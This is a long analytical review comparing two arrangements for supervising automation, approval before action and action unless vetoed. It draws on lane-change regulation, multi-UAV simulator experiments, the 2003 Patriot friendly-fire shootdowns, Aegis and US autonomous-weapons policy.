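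The arrangement that produces better performance can also leave people less aware. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), participants either steered a robot with some assistance or let it navigate by itself. In a simple task, the robot performed better by itself, though people who steered it seemed more aware of its surroundings. In a more complex task, where the automation failed more often, performance was better when people steered, but those who let the robot navigate detected obstacles better. Steering through a difficult space may leave people little attention for the surroundings.

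Billings treats engagement as a single quantity that rises as the operator does more. The robot results suggest that, past some point, doing more can leave people less aware, and requests for approval could have this effect too. For example, a driver who has to read and answer a message on the dashboard looks away from the road to do it.

### Good days and bad days

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on how much of a task to automate. According to *User Centered Design (VII)*, more automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload while the automation worked, but it also reduced their situation awareness and manual skill. Performance after a failure got worse as automation increased. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* quotes the slogan for this pattern, "the higher they are, the further they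 fall".

That review gives the number of studies as 14 and describes the overall effect of automation on performance as negative. This leaves out the most useful part of the finding, that the same automation can help on ordinary days and do harm when it fails. Whether the automation is worth using depends on how often it fails and how bad the failures are. Suppose it prevents one unit of loss in every hour of normal operation and adds 200 units to the loss from each failure. It then does more good than harm if failures are more than about 200 hours apart. If a failure could kill people, the added loss might be thousands of times larger.

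Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis found that harmful effects were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Under both consent and exception, the automation has already selected the action, so the lower level of automation under consent is not enough reason to read the meta-analysis as ranking it above exception. If action selection causes most of the harm, a designer worried about awareness may gain more by letting the operator choose among options, or by limiting the automation to analysis, than by adding an approval button after the automation has made its decision.

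Jamieson and Skraaning question whether levels of automation are a good guide to what will happen in a real plant. Replying to comments by Kaber, they write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, models from human factors research have been of little use in predicting performance. A student eliminating boxes on a screen works alone with one simple display, whereas a control room crew has procedures, alarms and years of training. Crews may still suffer from the out-of-the-loop problem, but this objection means that the level of automation alone is not a reliable guide to how well a particular crew will cope with a failure.

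### Automated lane changes

Drivers face these questions with much less training than pilots or control room crews. United Nations Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It distinguishes driver-confirmed manoeuvres, which the system proposes and carries out only if the driver agrees, from system-initiated manoeuvres, which the system starts without waiting. These correspond closely to management by consent and management by exception. Later amendments allowed system-initiated manoeuvres on motorways. The driver has to keep watching the road in both cases.

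*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* describes a classification by Merat and colleagues in which a driver is in the control loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the road, on the loop when only monitoring, and out of the loop when not monitoring. Approving a maneuver does not by itself put a driver in or on the loop. A driver who confirms a lane change while reading a phone is out of the loop, even if the car needed that confirmation to change lanes, while one who watches the mirrors as the car changes lanes by itself is on the loop.

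Drivers learn to check the mirror before they indicate, so a car that takes the indicator as consent to a lane change might preserve this habit. A confirmation button in a cockpit may have no such habit attached to it. When the car starts the manoeuvre itself, the driver does nothing that would prompt the check. This is a guess, though, and after several hundred confirmations with a clear lane every time, drivers may well keep indicating but stop checking the mirror.

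An approval can also go out of date before the car has finished changing lanes. A car in the next lane travelling 40 km/h faster closes the gap by about 11 metres every second. If it is 60 metres behind when the driver confirms, it will draw level in a little over five seconds, perhaps during the lane change. A driver who correctly saw an empty space beside the car also needed to predict where the other car would be. So whichever arrangement started the lane change, the driver supervises it by exception for the next few seconds and has to be ready to steer back.

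To find out which arrangement keeps drivers better informed, researchers would need to record where drivers look before confirming a lane change and during a veto window, then present both groups with the same unsafe gap in traffic. Counting confirmations and cancellations would not be enough. Both groups would also need the same amount of notice, since drivers told of a lane change five seconds ahead might check their mirrors more than drivers who must answer instantly, simply because they have more time.

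How the car communicates its next move may matter as much as who starts it. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, asked ten people to work out which of three moving targets a hidden operator was following with a joystick. The participants watched the targets and the operator's cursor on a screen. In one condition they also rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the operator's, and in another they watched that joystick without touching it. They identified the right target 88.3% of the time when they felt the movement, 84.7% when they saw it and 86.6% when they had only the screen. Only the difference between feeling and seeing was statistically significant, and the sample was small, so the result is tentative.

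The participants with a hand on the joystick were passive, with nothing to control or approve, yet they seem to have been somewhat better at telling what the operator was trying to do. Some who could only see the joystick said that it distracted them or that they ignored it. For a driver, the equivalent would be a light grip on a steering wheel that turns as the car begins to change lanes. The wheel turns whether or not the driver has confirmed the lane change, so a car could give this information under either arrangement, and the driver would not have to look away from the mirror.

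## Experiments comparing the two with unmanned aircraft

An operator in charge of four unmanned aircraft has more to watch than a driver confirming a lane change in one car. The operator may get a request from one aircraft while rerouting another, and the other two keep flying in the meantime. They then have to divide their attention among requests for consent and can more easily miss the chance to veto an action.

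Armed forces have been interested in this problem because they want fewer people per aircraft. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review of research on unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) noted that the American Predator and Shadow each needed a crew of two, and that the US military hoped to have one person control several aircraft instead. Researchers built simulators to find out how many aircraft one person could handle and with how much automation. Some of their experiments compared management by consent with management by exception on the same task, which most of the laboratory work on engagement and vigilance did not do.

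### An early win for consent

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people look for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. They worked under manual control, management by consent, and management by exception, in which the decision aid carried out its solution unless they rejected it within a set period. For some participants the aid was always right, and for the others it was right 95% of the time. The researchers did not tell participants which aid they had. They measured how efficiently participants completed the mission and how often they caught the aid's mistakes, and asked participants to rate their workload, situation awareness and trust in the automation.

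In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) summarise the result as a clear performance advantage for management by consent over both manual control and management by exception. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that consent also appeared to give the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. They add that when the aid was less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of aircraft grew, but trusted it more when they were actively involved in planning and carrying out decisions.

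The performance result is better evidence than the ratings, because people who have just approved a series of actions may feel well informed even when they aren't, as the airline pilots who approved faulty clearances probably did. Some of the advantage may have come from timing rather than better judgement. Under consent, an operator can start an action at once by approving it. If the aid under exception had to wait for the veto period to end, the same action would have started later, and the mission would have looked less efficient even with equally good supervision.

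Ruff and four colleagues published a follow-up in 2004, and later papers give conflicting accounts of its result. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell write that the moderate level of automation gave the best awareness and performance in the first study, but that in the second "there was no difference". The 2007 review, which Cummings and Mitchell wrote with two colleagues, cites both studies together as showing that consent was superior to exception. *Operator Scheduling Strategies* deserves somewhat more weight because it reports the two results separately, but it does not specify which conditions or measures were equal in the second study. Until the conflict is resolved, it would be a mistake to count the 2004 study as further evidence for consent.

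### Four aircraft on a strike mission

People most often contrast Ruff's experiment with Cummings and Mitchell's own. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft sent to destroy air defences. The aircraft had to strike each target within a short time window, as they might in a real operation if friendly forces were in the area at all other times. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. The participant had to keep them on schedule, steer them around new threats, add or remove targets when orders changed, and answer a commander's questions in a chat window.

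The experiment compared four versions of the software. They correspond roughly to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Version | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The schedule as a table of times | The operator |
| Timeline | The schedule as coloured bars | The operator |
| Recommending | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions to delay particular targets | The operator |
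| Exception | The timeline, with a countdown before each arming and firing | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

Under management by exception, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before the computer armed or fired, so operators had two chances to veto for each target. The computer followed the same rules of engagement as the operators and fired only when an armed aircraft was at its designated target during the permitted time.

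Twelve people took part, three with each version. Nine were officers or officer cadets and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated military unmanned aircraft, according to *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer laboratory report on the same experiment. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant flew two 30-minute missions, which ran about four times faster than a real strike. One mission had seven unexpected changes, such as a new threat or an aircraft failure. The other had 13, some coming two or three to a minute.

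Participants could score from 0 to 1,000 points. They earned points for hitting the right targets and checking the damage, and lost points for hitting wrong targets, flying through defended areas and returning late. With seven changes, the four versions produced similar scores. With 13, scores fell, and people using the recommending version did worse than everyone else. Cummings and Mitchell found no statistically significant difference between manual control, the timeline and management by exception.

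That last result is weak evidence that management by exception and manual control are equally good, because the experiment could have missed a considerable difference in either direction. A simple comparison between two groups of three has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three standard deviations, which would be enormous. The transparency effect described earlier was 0.43 standard deviations.

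### How good advice made things worse

The recommending version looked for periods when several aircraft would need attention at once. It highlighted them on the timeline, dimmed the rest, and suggested delaying a target to spread the work. The researchers had expected this to help.

However, a suggestion solved only one clash at a time and could create another one later. The operator also had to request the delay, and the chance of getting it fell from almost certain 15 minutes ahead to zero just before the deadline. Mitchell and colleagues observed that participants often kept asking until the last possible moment, even when they would have done better to give up on the target. They made more requests than people with the other versions, and meanwhile neglected aircraft that needed their attention.

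The highlighting seems to have encouraged this. Predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead, but the display did not show the difference. Under pressure, participants treated them all as equally likely and tried to perfect the whole schedule. Participants with the plain table never asked for a delay to relieve a future busy period. They dealt with whichever deadline they were about to miss, which worked quite well.

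Some people also coped with overload better than others. Cummings and Mitchell describe one participant who concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. These are only two examples, but they suggest that neglecting some of the work can be a better strategy than dividing attention evenly. What the automation does when the operator doesn't respond would then determine whether the neglected aircraft fired at their scheduled targets.

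### Aware of the situation but hitting wrong targets

Cummings and Mitchell report that people using management by exception had the best understanding of what was happening at the time, though the overall difference between versions was only marginally significant (p = 0.084). They were no better at predicting what would happen next. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that having fewer actions to perform gave them more time to watch the screens.

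The two accounts of the experiment differ on how the researchers measured this understanding. According to the article, the scores came from answers to the questions in the chat window. But in the longer report, Mitchell and colleagues write that those answers did not agree with observers' ratings, so they dropped the answers and used the ratings. The article's p-values match those in the longer report for the ratings, so the result is probably based on the observers' ratings.

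The claim that management by exception improved awareness is doubtful, because the way awareness was rated seems to favour it. The score for understanding current events combined how often an operator left an aircraft under fire in a defended area with how long aircraft circled at missed or cancelled targets because the operator had lost track. Aircraft often circled because the operator forgot to arm and fire. Under exception the computer did both, so operators could score well without having to remember either step. Also, with three people per group, some of the reported p-values seem possible only if the tests counted each person's two missions separately, which would overstate the certainty of the results.

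Another measure gave the opposite result. Mitchell and colleagues timed how quickly participants answered the commander's questions, to estimate how much attention they had to spare. People under exception took about as long as people under manual control, and longer on average than those with the other two versions. Participants' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly. If exception frees the operator's attention, these measures should have shown it. The researchers suggest that these operators had to work harder to keep track of actions they were not performing, much like the air traffic controllers who had to keep watching conflicts they could cancel but not resolve early.

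The most serious errors involved cancelled targets. Occasionally, a red message with an alert sound removed a target from the orders. An operator who missed the message or reacted too late could destroy a target that was no longer approved. This happened seven times in the mission with 13 changes and once in the other mission. Operators under manual control made the most of these errors, and those under management by exception made more than those with the timeline or the recommending version, but the differences among the four versions were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878).

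Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless suggest that management by exception made people complacent, and describe the result as possible automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes or does without looking for evidence against it. They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for lower-risk work such as reconnaissance. They may well be right, but this evidence is weak, because complacency about automatic firing cannot explain why people who fired every weapon themselves made the most errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that those people made errors because they had a heavy workload and had come to scan the table automatically.

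The executive summary of the longer report uses stronger words, stating that management by exception had "a greater number of catastrophic events", in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target. The body calls them critical events and defines them as strikes on targets that the orders had ruled out. It mentions friendly forces and civilians to explain why such errors matter in real operations. The summary omits that manual control had more of these events and that the differences could easily be due to chance.

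By a rough count, people under exception made these errors at about the average rate, so there is little to explain. Each participant should have received five cancellation orders over the two missions, or 60 for all 12 participants and 15 for the three under exception. Mitchell and colleagues count 13 correct cancellations under exception, which would leave about two errors. Two errors in 15 orders is 13%, the same rate as eight in 60 for all participants. The count is rough because the number of orders that mattered varied with how each mission went.

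Participants made five of the 13 correct cancellations through the veto box. In the other eight cases, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the situation well and were not just clicking on boxes. These eight cancellations also did not depend on the veto box, because operators could change the plan as soon as the order arrived.

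The overall score gave these errors surprisingly little weight. A participant lost 45 points for hitting a wrong target, the value of an average correct one. A bad action therefore lowered the score about as much as a missed good one, and under the model of the two defaults, a system that is right most of the time should then act without waiting. A commander would not accept that weighting if the wrong target might be a friendly unit. The respectable score of management by exception should not be applied to real weapons without changing the weights.

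### A request to fire that nobody had to answer

Cummings and Mitchell compare their recommending version with Ruff's consent condition and write that consent, in this form, produced the worst performance. The two are quite different, because the recommending version advised on the schedule but never proposed firing a weapon for the operator to approve. The operator armed and fired by hand, as in the manual version.

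Mitchell and colleagues deliberately left out level 5, which is management by consent, because they considered levels 3 and 5 too similar to levels 4 and 6. That may have been reasonable for a study of scheduling aids, but levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. An operator who overlooks both the red message and the box on the timeline holds fire at level 5 but destroys the cancelled target at level 6.

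Cummings, Bruni and colleagues then repeated the mislabelling in their review, which cites this experiment and one on a similar scheduling aid as evidence that performance can drop sharply under consent when workload rises. Their table of automation levels also merges levels 4 and 5 into one category called management by consent. A reader who followed these citations could easily believe that researchers had tested approval of weapon release and found that it worked poorly.

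The experiment contains some indirect evidence about consent. In the manual and timeline versions, the operator had to press one button to arm and another to fire, which is at least as much involvement as pressing "approve". Yet the manual group hit the most cancelled targets, while the timeline group was among those that hit the fewest. If this difference was not due to chance, it was due to the display. The experiment therefore gives no sign that requiring the operator to act is enough to prevent a wrong strike.

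The 2007 review describes work by Dunlap in which unmanned combat aircraft proposed plans, and the operator could accept or reject each plan or submit a different one. Dunlap tried four, six and eight aircraft and settled on four. In one experiment, operators began "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the aircraft struck more non-targets. Billings had feared this kind of perfunctory approval, and it appeared in a task where the consequences were supposed to be lethal. The experiment shows that consent can fail in this way, but not that a veto would have worked better with the same proposals.

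A fair test would change only the default in the exception version. The same box would appear at the same moment with the same countdown, but at zero the aircraft would hold fire unless the operator had clicked "approve". Any difference in wrong or missed targets would then come from the default and from how people behaved under it. Cummings and Mitchell's simulator could have run this comparison with very little extra programming.

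### Who the operators are

The same arrangement might suit some operators better than others. Supervising a group of unmanned aircraft looks more like the work of an air traffic controller, who watches many aircraft and gives each an occasional instruction, than that of a pilot, who knows one aircraft very well.

Reynolds tested this idea in a 2009 thesis. Pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a background in human factors used an unmanned aircraft simulator under management by consent and management by exception. Reynolds found no significant differences between the groups in performance, workload or situation awareness. This is some evidence against reserving the job for pilots, but it does not rule out an effect of experience. Skills learned in a cockpit or at a radar screen may matter less in a simulator that is new to everyone, and more after months of practice.

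Experience with the system may matter more than a person's former profession. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had at most two hours of training, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change significantly with experts. People who have used a system for a year will know which of its actions to check, but they may also have stopped checking the rest.

Personality may affect which arrangement people prefer. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of later US Air Force experiments on supervising several unmanned aircraft. In one, participants could change the level of automation for analysing images whenever they liked. Highly extraverted people chose the highest level, where they had to respond only to veto the computer's recommendation, while less extraverted people chose a level that required their consent.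 The correlation was very strong, but operators who prefer working by exception are not necessarily good at it.

When participants chose the level of automation themselves, they took slightly longer over the images than when a system adjusted it according to their performance, but they were slightly better at detecting unexpected changes elsewhere. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that deciding how much to delegate may itself help keep the operator alert. If so, choosing the level involves operators in a way that approving or vetoing individual actions does not.

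### How many aircraft one person can supervise

An arrangement that works well with four aircraft may fail with ten. The usual objection to management by consent is that more aircraft make more requests, until the operator becomes a bottleneck, as Taylor's manager did with his letters. Researchers have tried to measure this effect.

An early formula, devised for ground robots, divides the time a vehicle can look after itself by the time the operator needs to spend on it:

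number of vehicles = N/I + 1

Here N is the neglect time, or how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and I is the interaction time, or how long the operator takes to restore that performance. If each vehicle can run unattended for 240 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, the operator can serve four others in the meantime, for a total of five.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that this is too optimistic, because vehicles also have to wait. Sometimes the operator is busy with another vehicle, and sometimes the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. If W is the total of these waits, the formula becomes

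number of vehicles = N/(I + W) + 1

In the invented example, an average wait of 60 seconds cuts the number from five to three. Cummings and Mitchell also include in I the time a vehicle spends in trouble while the operator works out what to do.

They applied both formulas to the mission with 13 changes, using data from the same 12 participants. Including the waits cut the predicted number of aircraft by 36% under management by exception and by as much as 67% under the other versions. Management by exception did better because aircraft did not have to wait for somebody to arm and fire their weapons, but the operator still had to notice everything else.

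Most of the waiting came from problems that the operator had not noticed, which accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. Queuing behind another aircraft accounted for only 5% and 11%. Faster controls or fewer requests for approval to fire would shorten the queues, but they would not alert the operator to an aircraft heading into a defended area. That requires a display or an alarm that draws attention to the aircraft.

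The 36% also reflects a mix of management by exception and manual work. The computer armed and fired by exception, but participants replanned the routes by hand, and the problems they failed to notice included routes. If the aircraft had also steered around threats unless somebody objected, the loss might have been smaller, or larger if operators then paid even less attention to the map. The formula gives an upper limit under simplifying assumptions, so 36% is best taken as a sign that waiting remains substantial when the computer does the firing.

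Comparisons across studies seem at first to favour management by exception. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compiled the largest number of vehicles that one person had handled effectively in each of several experiments. The number was four or five in systems where the operator approved decisions about the mission, and eight to 12 in systems with more automation. They link the higher numbers to the introduction of management by exception.

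The researchers' own table does not quite support this link. The highest number, 12, came from a study of Tomahawk missiles, whose mission decisions they classified under consent. The missiles flew and navigated entirely by themselves, so the operator dealt only with high-level decisions about goals. Apparently one person can manage a dozen vehicles by consent if the vehicles seldom send requests. The table can't settle the matter, because the researchers assigned these levels after the fact and the studies used different simulators and different standards for "effective". But it does suggest that the number of requests limits capacity more than the need for approval as such.

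Experiments with real operators show that the number of aircraft one person can handle depends heavily on the task. Porat and colleagues studied highly experienced operators of military unmanned aircraft and concluded that one person could supervise up to 15 aircraft with a moderate level of automation, but could control the missions and cameras of no more than three. When the task was to watch for technical faults, operators with the original display needed five minutes to check each of five aircraft. The researchers then showed all five on one screen and marked the abnormal values, without changing who approved what, and the time fell to two minutes. It stayed there when they doubled the number of aircraft to ten.

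Porat and colleagues stopped trying to increase the number of aircraft per person and began to study teams. A team generally did better than one operator controlling the same number of aircraft, except when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped. So when requests for approval overwhelm one operator, adding a second operator may work better than letting the automation act unless it is vetoed.

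### Why the results disagree

The table below sets out the experiments that people cite as comparisons of the two arrangements.

| Experiment | Task and participants | What consent meant | What exception meant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 | Finding targets with one, two or four aircraft; 12 people | The aid acted once the operator approved | The aid acted unless the operator rejected its solution within a set period | Consent performed better than exception and manual control |
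| Ruff and colleagues, 2004 | Supervising up to four aircraft | As in 2002 | As in 2002 | Later papers disagree: either no difference or consent ahead |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Strike missions with four aircraft; 12 people, three per version | No true consent version; the nearest one advised on schedules | The computer armed and fired unless vetoed, with up to 30 seconds' notice | Exception scored about the same as manual control; the advice on schedules scored worst |
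| Reynolds, 2009 | Unmanned aircraft simulator; pilots, controllers and human factors participants | Automation acted with approval | Automation acted unless vetoed | No significant differences between the groups |

Ruff and colleagues found that management by consent worked better than management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell found that management by exception worked better than a scheduling aid that made recommendations and distracted operators. These results are compatible, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from counting that aid as management by consent.

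The tasks also tested different kinds of failure. In the 2002 experiment the aid was sometimes wrong, so the operator had to examine its proposals, and a request for approval prompted them to do that. In the strike missions the computer followed its rules correctly, and the danger came from a change of orders that arrived in another window. A request to approve the strike would have helped only if it had reminded the operator to check the latest orders. A box reading "Fire on target 7, cancelled two minutes ago" would have helped under either management by consent or management by exception.

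The arrangements also differed in how much of the job they covered. In the strike missions, management by exception applied to weapons, while participants planned routes manually. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that participants saw firing as the computer's responsibility and planning as their own, which would explain why they were more willing to remove a target from the plan than to press the veto. The later Air Force experiments suggest that mixing levels of automation causes a more general problem. Ruff and Calhoun report that people worked faster when two consecutive tasks, assigning jobs to aircraft and choosing their routes, had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. They think people lost track of which level applied to which task.

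Those experiments also fit the 2002 result. When the level of automation was high and the automation had been right for a while, participants tended to miss a routing error that they were more likely to catch when they did more of the task themselves. The high and low levels did not correspond exactly to exception and consent, so this is supporting evidence at best. In an earlier experiment of the same series, high automation made people slower because they spent time checking an aid they knew to be imperfect. People supervising by exception can therefore check too little and miss errors, or check so carefully that they lose the speed advantage.

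On balance, the direct evidence favours consent for a few aircraft and an imperfect aid, but it depends on one small experiment. None of these studies establishes which arrangement leads to fewer wrong strikes. To detect a fall in the error rate from 13% to 5% with 80% probability, researchers would need about 200 cancelled targets under each arrangement. At five targets per participant, that means 40 people under each, and more if a few careless people make most of the errors. Cummings and Mitchell had three people under exception and none under consent.

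## Friendly fire and targeting errors in military systems

Air defence crews face much the same decision as the participants in the simulated strike missions, but with real missiles. Their equipment lets them work by consent or by exception. Patriot, the US Army's main air defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a psychologist's account of more than 35 years' work on the Patriot missile system, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, which is management by consent, Patriot fires only if the crew authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, which is management by exception, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, so a brief chance to veto remains after launch.

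Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly objects would be in the way. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a crew to manage each step. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all or nothing. A crew using it had few chances to influence an engagement, whereas NASA's air traffic software left drastic solutions to the controller.

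### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

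The inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was "operating in autonomous mode". By "autonomous", the inquiry meant that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

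The British summary does not give the engagement mode, but the crew was probably working by consent. It states that the crew launched the missile, and it considers what would have happened if they had "delayed firing". Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Only the Tornado fits that description, because Patriot fired on friendly aircraft just twice in that war and Hawley's account puts the other case in automatic mode.

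If so, Patriot would have held fire unless the crew acted. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting a little longer might have saved the aircraft. But the Army had trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and holding fire by default gives little protection when crews have learned to approve at once.

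Many of the causes the inquiry identified were unrelated to the battery's operating mode. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. In automatic mode, the same classification would also have led to a launch unless somebody had stopped it.

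### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing. This effectively added a form of consent to management by exception, since nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Radar interference then produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

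The director had removed the only barrier to a launch without meaning to approve one. The order only prepared the batteries to fire in one mode, but it acted as a command to fire in the other. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. As with the runway change that deletes altitude restrictions, a prompt could have stated the consequence, for example "Ready status will launch at this track".

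Hawley does not say how long the director had. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor after launch, because it believed there was enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. His objection seems fair, because the director could have used the veto only after realising, while the interceptor was already on its way, that the order had caused a launch and that the ballistic missile might not be real.

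### How often Patriot was right

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. They also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the 11 engagements were friendly fire. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

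The 18% combines two different records. When Patriot reported a ballistic missile and a battery fired, the report was right nine times out of ten. The one time a crew fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, the target was the Tornado. In the model of the two defaults, a system that is right 90% of the time should fire if the operator doesn't answer, provided a wrong launch does less than nine times as much harm as a missed missile. A ballistic missile that gets through can kill many people, so management by exception may well have been the better default for ballistic missiles. One case can't establish an error rate for anti-radiation missiles, but the overly broad criteria are another reason to think those classifications needed more checking.

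The volume of friendly air traffic also increased the risk. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days in which Iraq fired those nine missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile. The Defense Science Board estimated that up to 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of misclassifying one could lead to deaths. The same software in the same mode would have been much safer in a war with few friendly aircraft and many missiles, which is roughly what its designers had in mind.

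The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that the links between Patriot and other air defence systems were weak. It also criticised an operating protocol that was "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. It recommended more operator oversight and control, as well as new displays, software and training. These additions were necessary because an operator who saw the same symbol and had the same training would probably still have approved the launch against the Tornado.

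Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army trained crews less and staffed them with less experienced people. The general who asked for his help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its mode.

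After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Consent had to come from outside the battery, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley writes that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the consequences the delay would have had are unknown.

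### The Navy and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system offers almost the same choices as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare the settings, which the table below simplifies.

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| The crew identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
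| The computer picks out threats and the crew decides whether to fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| The computer fires unless the crew stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The Army favoured the automatic mode for its speed, while the Navy preferred people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in an Aegis engagement, and they can identify tracks by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might not be working properly.

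Requiring a person's approval did not prevent a far deadlier mistake in July 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado after trusting a wrong classification, the *Vincennes* crew overlooked a correct one. An approval requirement can't prevent this kind of error because the error begins with the people giving approval.

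The 1991 manual also weakens its own warning about IFF by instructing sailors that, if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Tornado's missing reply had counted against it in much the same way. A crew working by consent can therefore hold fire by default and still treat a missing reply as a reason to shoot.

### What US policy requires

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in January 2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also lets operators stop engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable.

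Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, and its automatic mode fits that of an operator-supervised weapon. Semi-autonomous operation is not quite the same as management by consent, because the weapon may find possible targets, rank them and choose when to fire, and the operator may select a group of targets with one decision. A commander could therefore comply with the definition without approving each shot.

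The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a fixed level or require a person to approve every strike. Those who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the weapons must be tested realistically. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These reviews aren't required for certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers.

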